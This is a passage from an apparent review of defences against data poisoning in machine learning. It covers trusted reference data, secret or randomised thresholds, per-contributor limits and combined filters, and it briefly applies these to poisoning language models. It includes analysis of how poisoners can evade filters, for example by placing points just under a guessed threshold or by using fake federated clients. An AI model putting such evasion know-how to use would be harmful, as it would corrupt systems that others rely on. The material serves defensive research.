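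BrownBoost and RobustBoost have bounded, non-convex losses. Koh and colleagues suggest such losses as a possible defence because no poisoned sample can then have an unlimited loss. They also warn that non-convex training lets an attacker try to steer the model towards a poor solution that it can't easily leave. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happens with these boosters.

### Trusted reference data

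A defender can keep poison from distorting a filter by fitting the filter to data that the poisoner can't reach. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, the same pair of filters allowed at most 4% error on the digits when they used the true class centres, and 40% when they used centres computed from data with 30% poison.

Finding a centre may also take much less trusted data than training a model. With 784 independent features of unit variance, the mean of 100 trusted samples is typically off by √(784/100) = 2.8, while individual samples lie about 28 from the true centre. Real pixels are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

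Trusted data also improves neighbour filters. Paudice and colleagues measured each sample's distance only to trusted neighbours. This prevented poisoned samples from making one another look normal, as they could when Koh and colleagues measured distances within the poisoned data.

Even a filter that used the true class centres did not protect the IMDB classifier, because plenty of harmful poison could still pass through it. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without rejecting too many unusual clean samples. They also warn that defences using a trusted set are particularly vulnerable if poison gets into that set, for instance as clean-label samples that the people checking it don't notice. Mouri and colleagues found that trusted data on the server can help in federated learning, but storing client data there violates a basic principle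 of federated learning.

### Secret and random thresholds

A defender could keep the threshold secret, but Steinhardt and colleagues point out that security experts consider it poor practice to rely on secrecy, and that a determined attacker can often work out a system's details. The attacks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues and of Mouri and colleagues succeeded without any knowledge of which defence was in use.

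Secrecy helped in some of Koh and colleagues' tests, in which the attacker was wrong about how the defender trained the Enron classifier. When the defender used a different loss function or went through the data only once, the attacks still worked against every filter except the one based on loss, which greatly reduced the damage. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker expected and filtered by distance from the class centre, the classifier's error fell below 10% under one attack but stayed at 22% under another. Secrecy about the model therefore seems to help mainly when the filter depends on that model.

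Keeping the threshold secret also does little to stop a cautious poisoner. One who guesses that it lies between 2 and 5 can place the poisoned points at 2 and still shift the mean by 2ε.

The defender could instead draw the threshold at random after the data arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 5, and ignore the effect of the poison on the median and the MAD. Poison at k standard deviations, for k in that range, then passes with probability (5 − k)/3 and shifts the mean by an average of

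ε × k(5 − k)/3

The poisoner does best at k = 2.5, where the average shift is 2.1ε. The random threshold discards 0.57% of clean values on average, the same as a fixed threshold of 2.77, which would allow a shift of 2.8ε. Randomizing the threshold therefore reduces the poisoner's average shift by about a quarter for the same loss of clean data. That is useful but modest, and an operator who retrains every week gives the poisoner a new draw each time.

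Random cut-offs are better supported in spectral filtering, where they are part of a method with proven error bounds. Those bounds hold even if the poisoner knows the rule, as long as they can't predict which cut-off will be drawn.

### Limits on each contributor

If each account can supply only a few samples, a poisoner needs many accounts. A defender can also limit each contributor's influence on a voting ensemble by assigning data to models according to who sent it. Levine and Feizi's argument should then apply to contributors instead of samples, because everything from one contributor goes to one model and can change at most one vote. In the earlier example with 35 votes against 12, the prediction would withstand 11 dishonest contributors, however many samples each sent.

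This only works if accounts are hard to obtain. Mouri and colleagues report that attacks on federated learning typically need to control about 20% of the clients, which would be 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants. Controlling that many real devices is difficult, but unless the operator verifies who takes part, an attacker can create fake clients cheaply with emulators. Malware can also compromise many genuine devices, which verification wouldn't exclude.

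Contributors may also share the same weakness. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that industrial sensors often come from only a few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one sensor can compromise many others with little extra effort. For language models, a limit of one document per account would force the poisoner in the 500-document illustration to open 500 accounts, which may not be hard. Both points concern the attacker's effort and don't measure how much protection a given limit provides.

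### Combined defences

Koh and colleagues' results show that adding a filter helps only if it removes poison that the others miss. The slab filter complemented the distance filter because it measured distance in the direction that matters for classification. The filters based on neighbours and on directions of variation added nothing, because poison that passed the first two filters could easily pass these too.

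Each filter also removes clean data. If five filters each independently discard 5% of the clean samples, together they discard about 23%.

Information that isn't in the features can strengthen a combination of defences. Koh and colleagues cite 2008 work by Cretu and colleagues, who used each sample's arrival time and assumed that an attack would affect only short periods of a long training set. Boiling-frog poisoning violates that assumption, so the defender would also need a trusted reference that doesn't drift with the data.

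A defender can also combine defences that limit the poisoner in different ways. A filter with trusted centres limits how far away a poisoned sample can lie, and an ensemble with a limit per contributor restricts how many votes the sample can change. Few researchers have built such combinations, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work. Abad and colleagues found that less than 5% of the defences they reviewed spanned more than one stage, such as cleaning the data and then inspecting the trained model.
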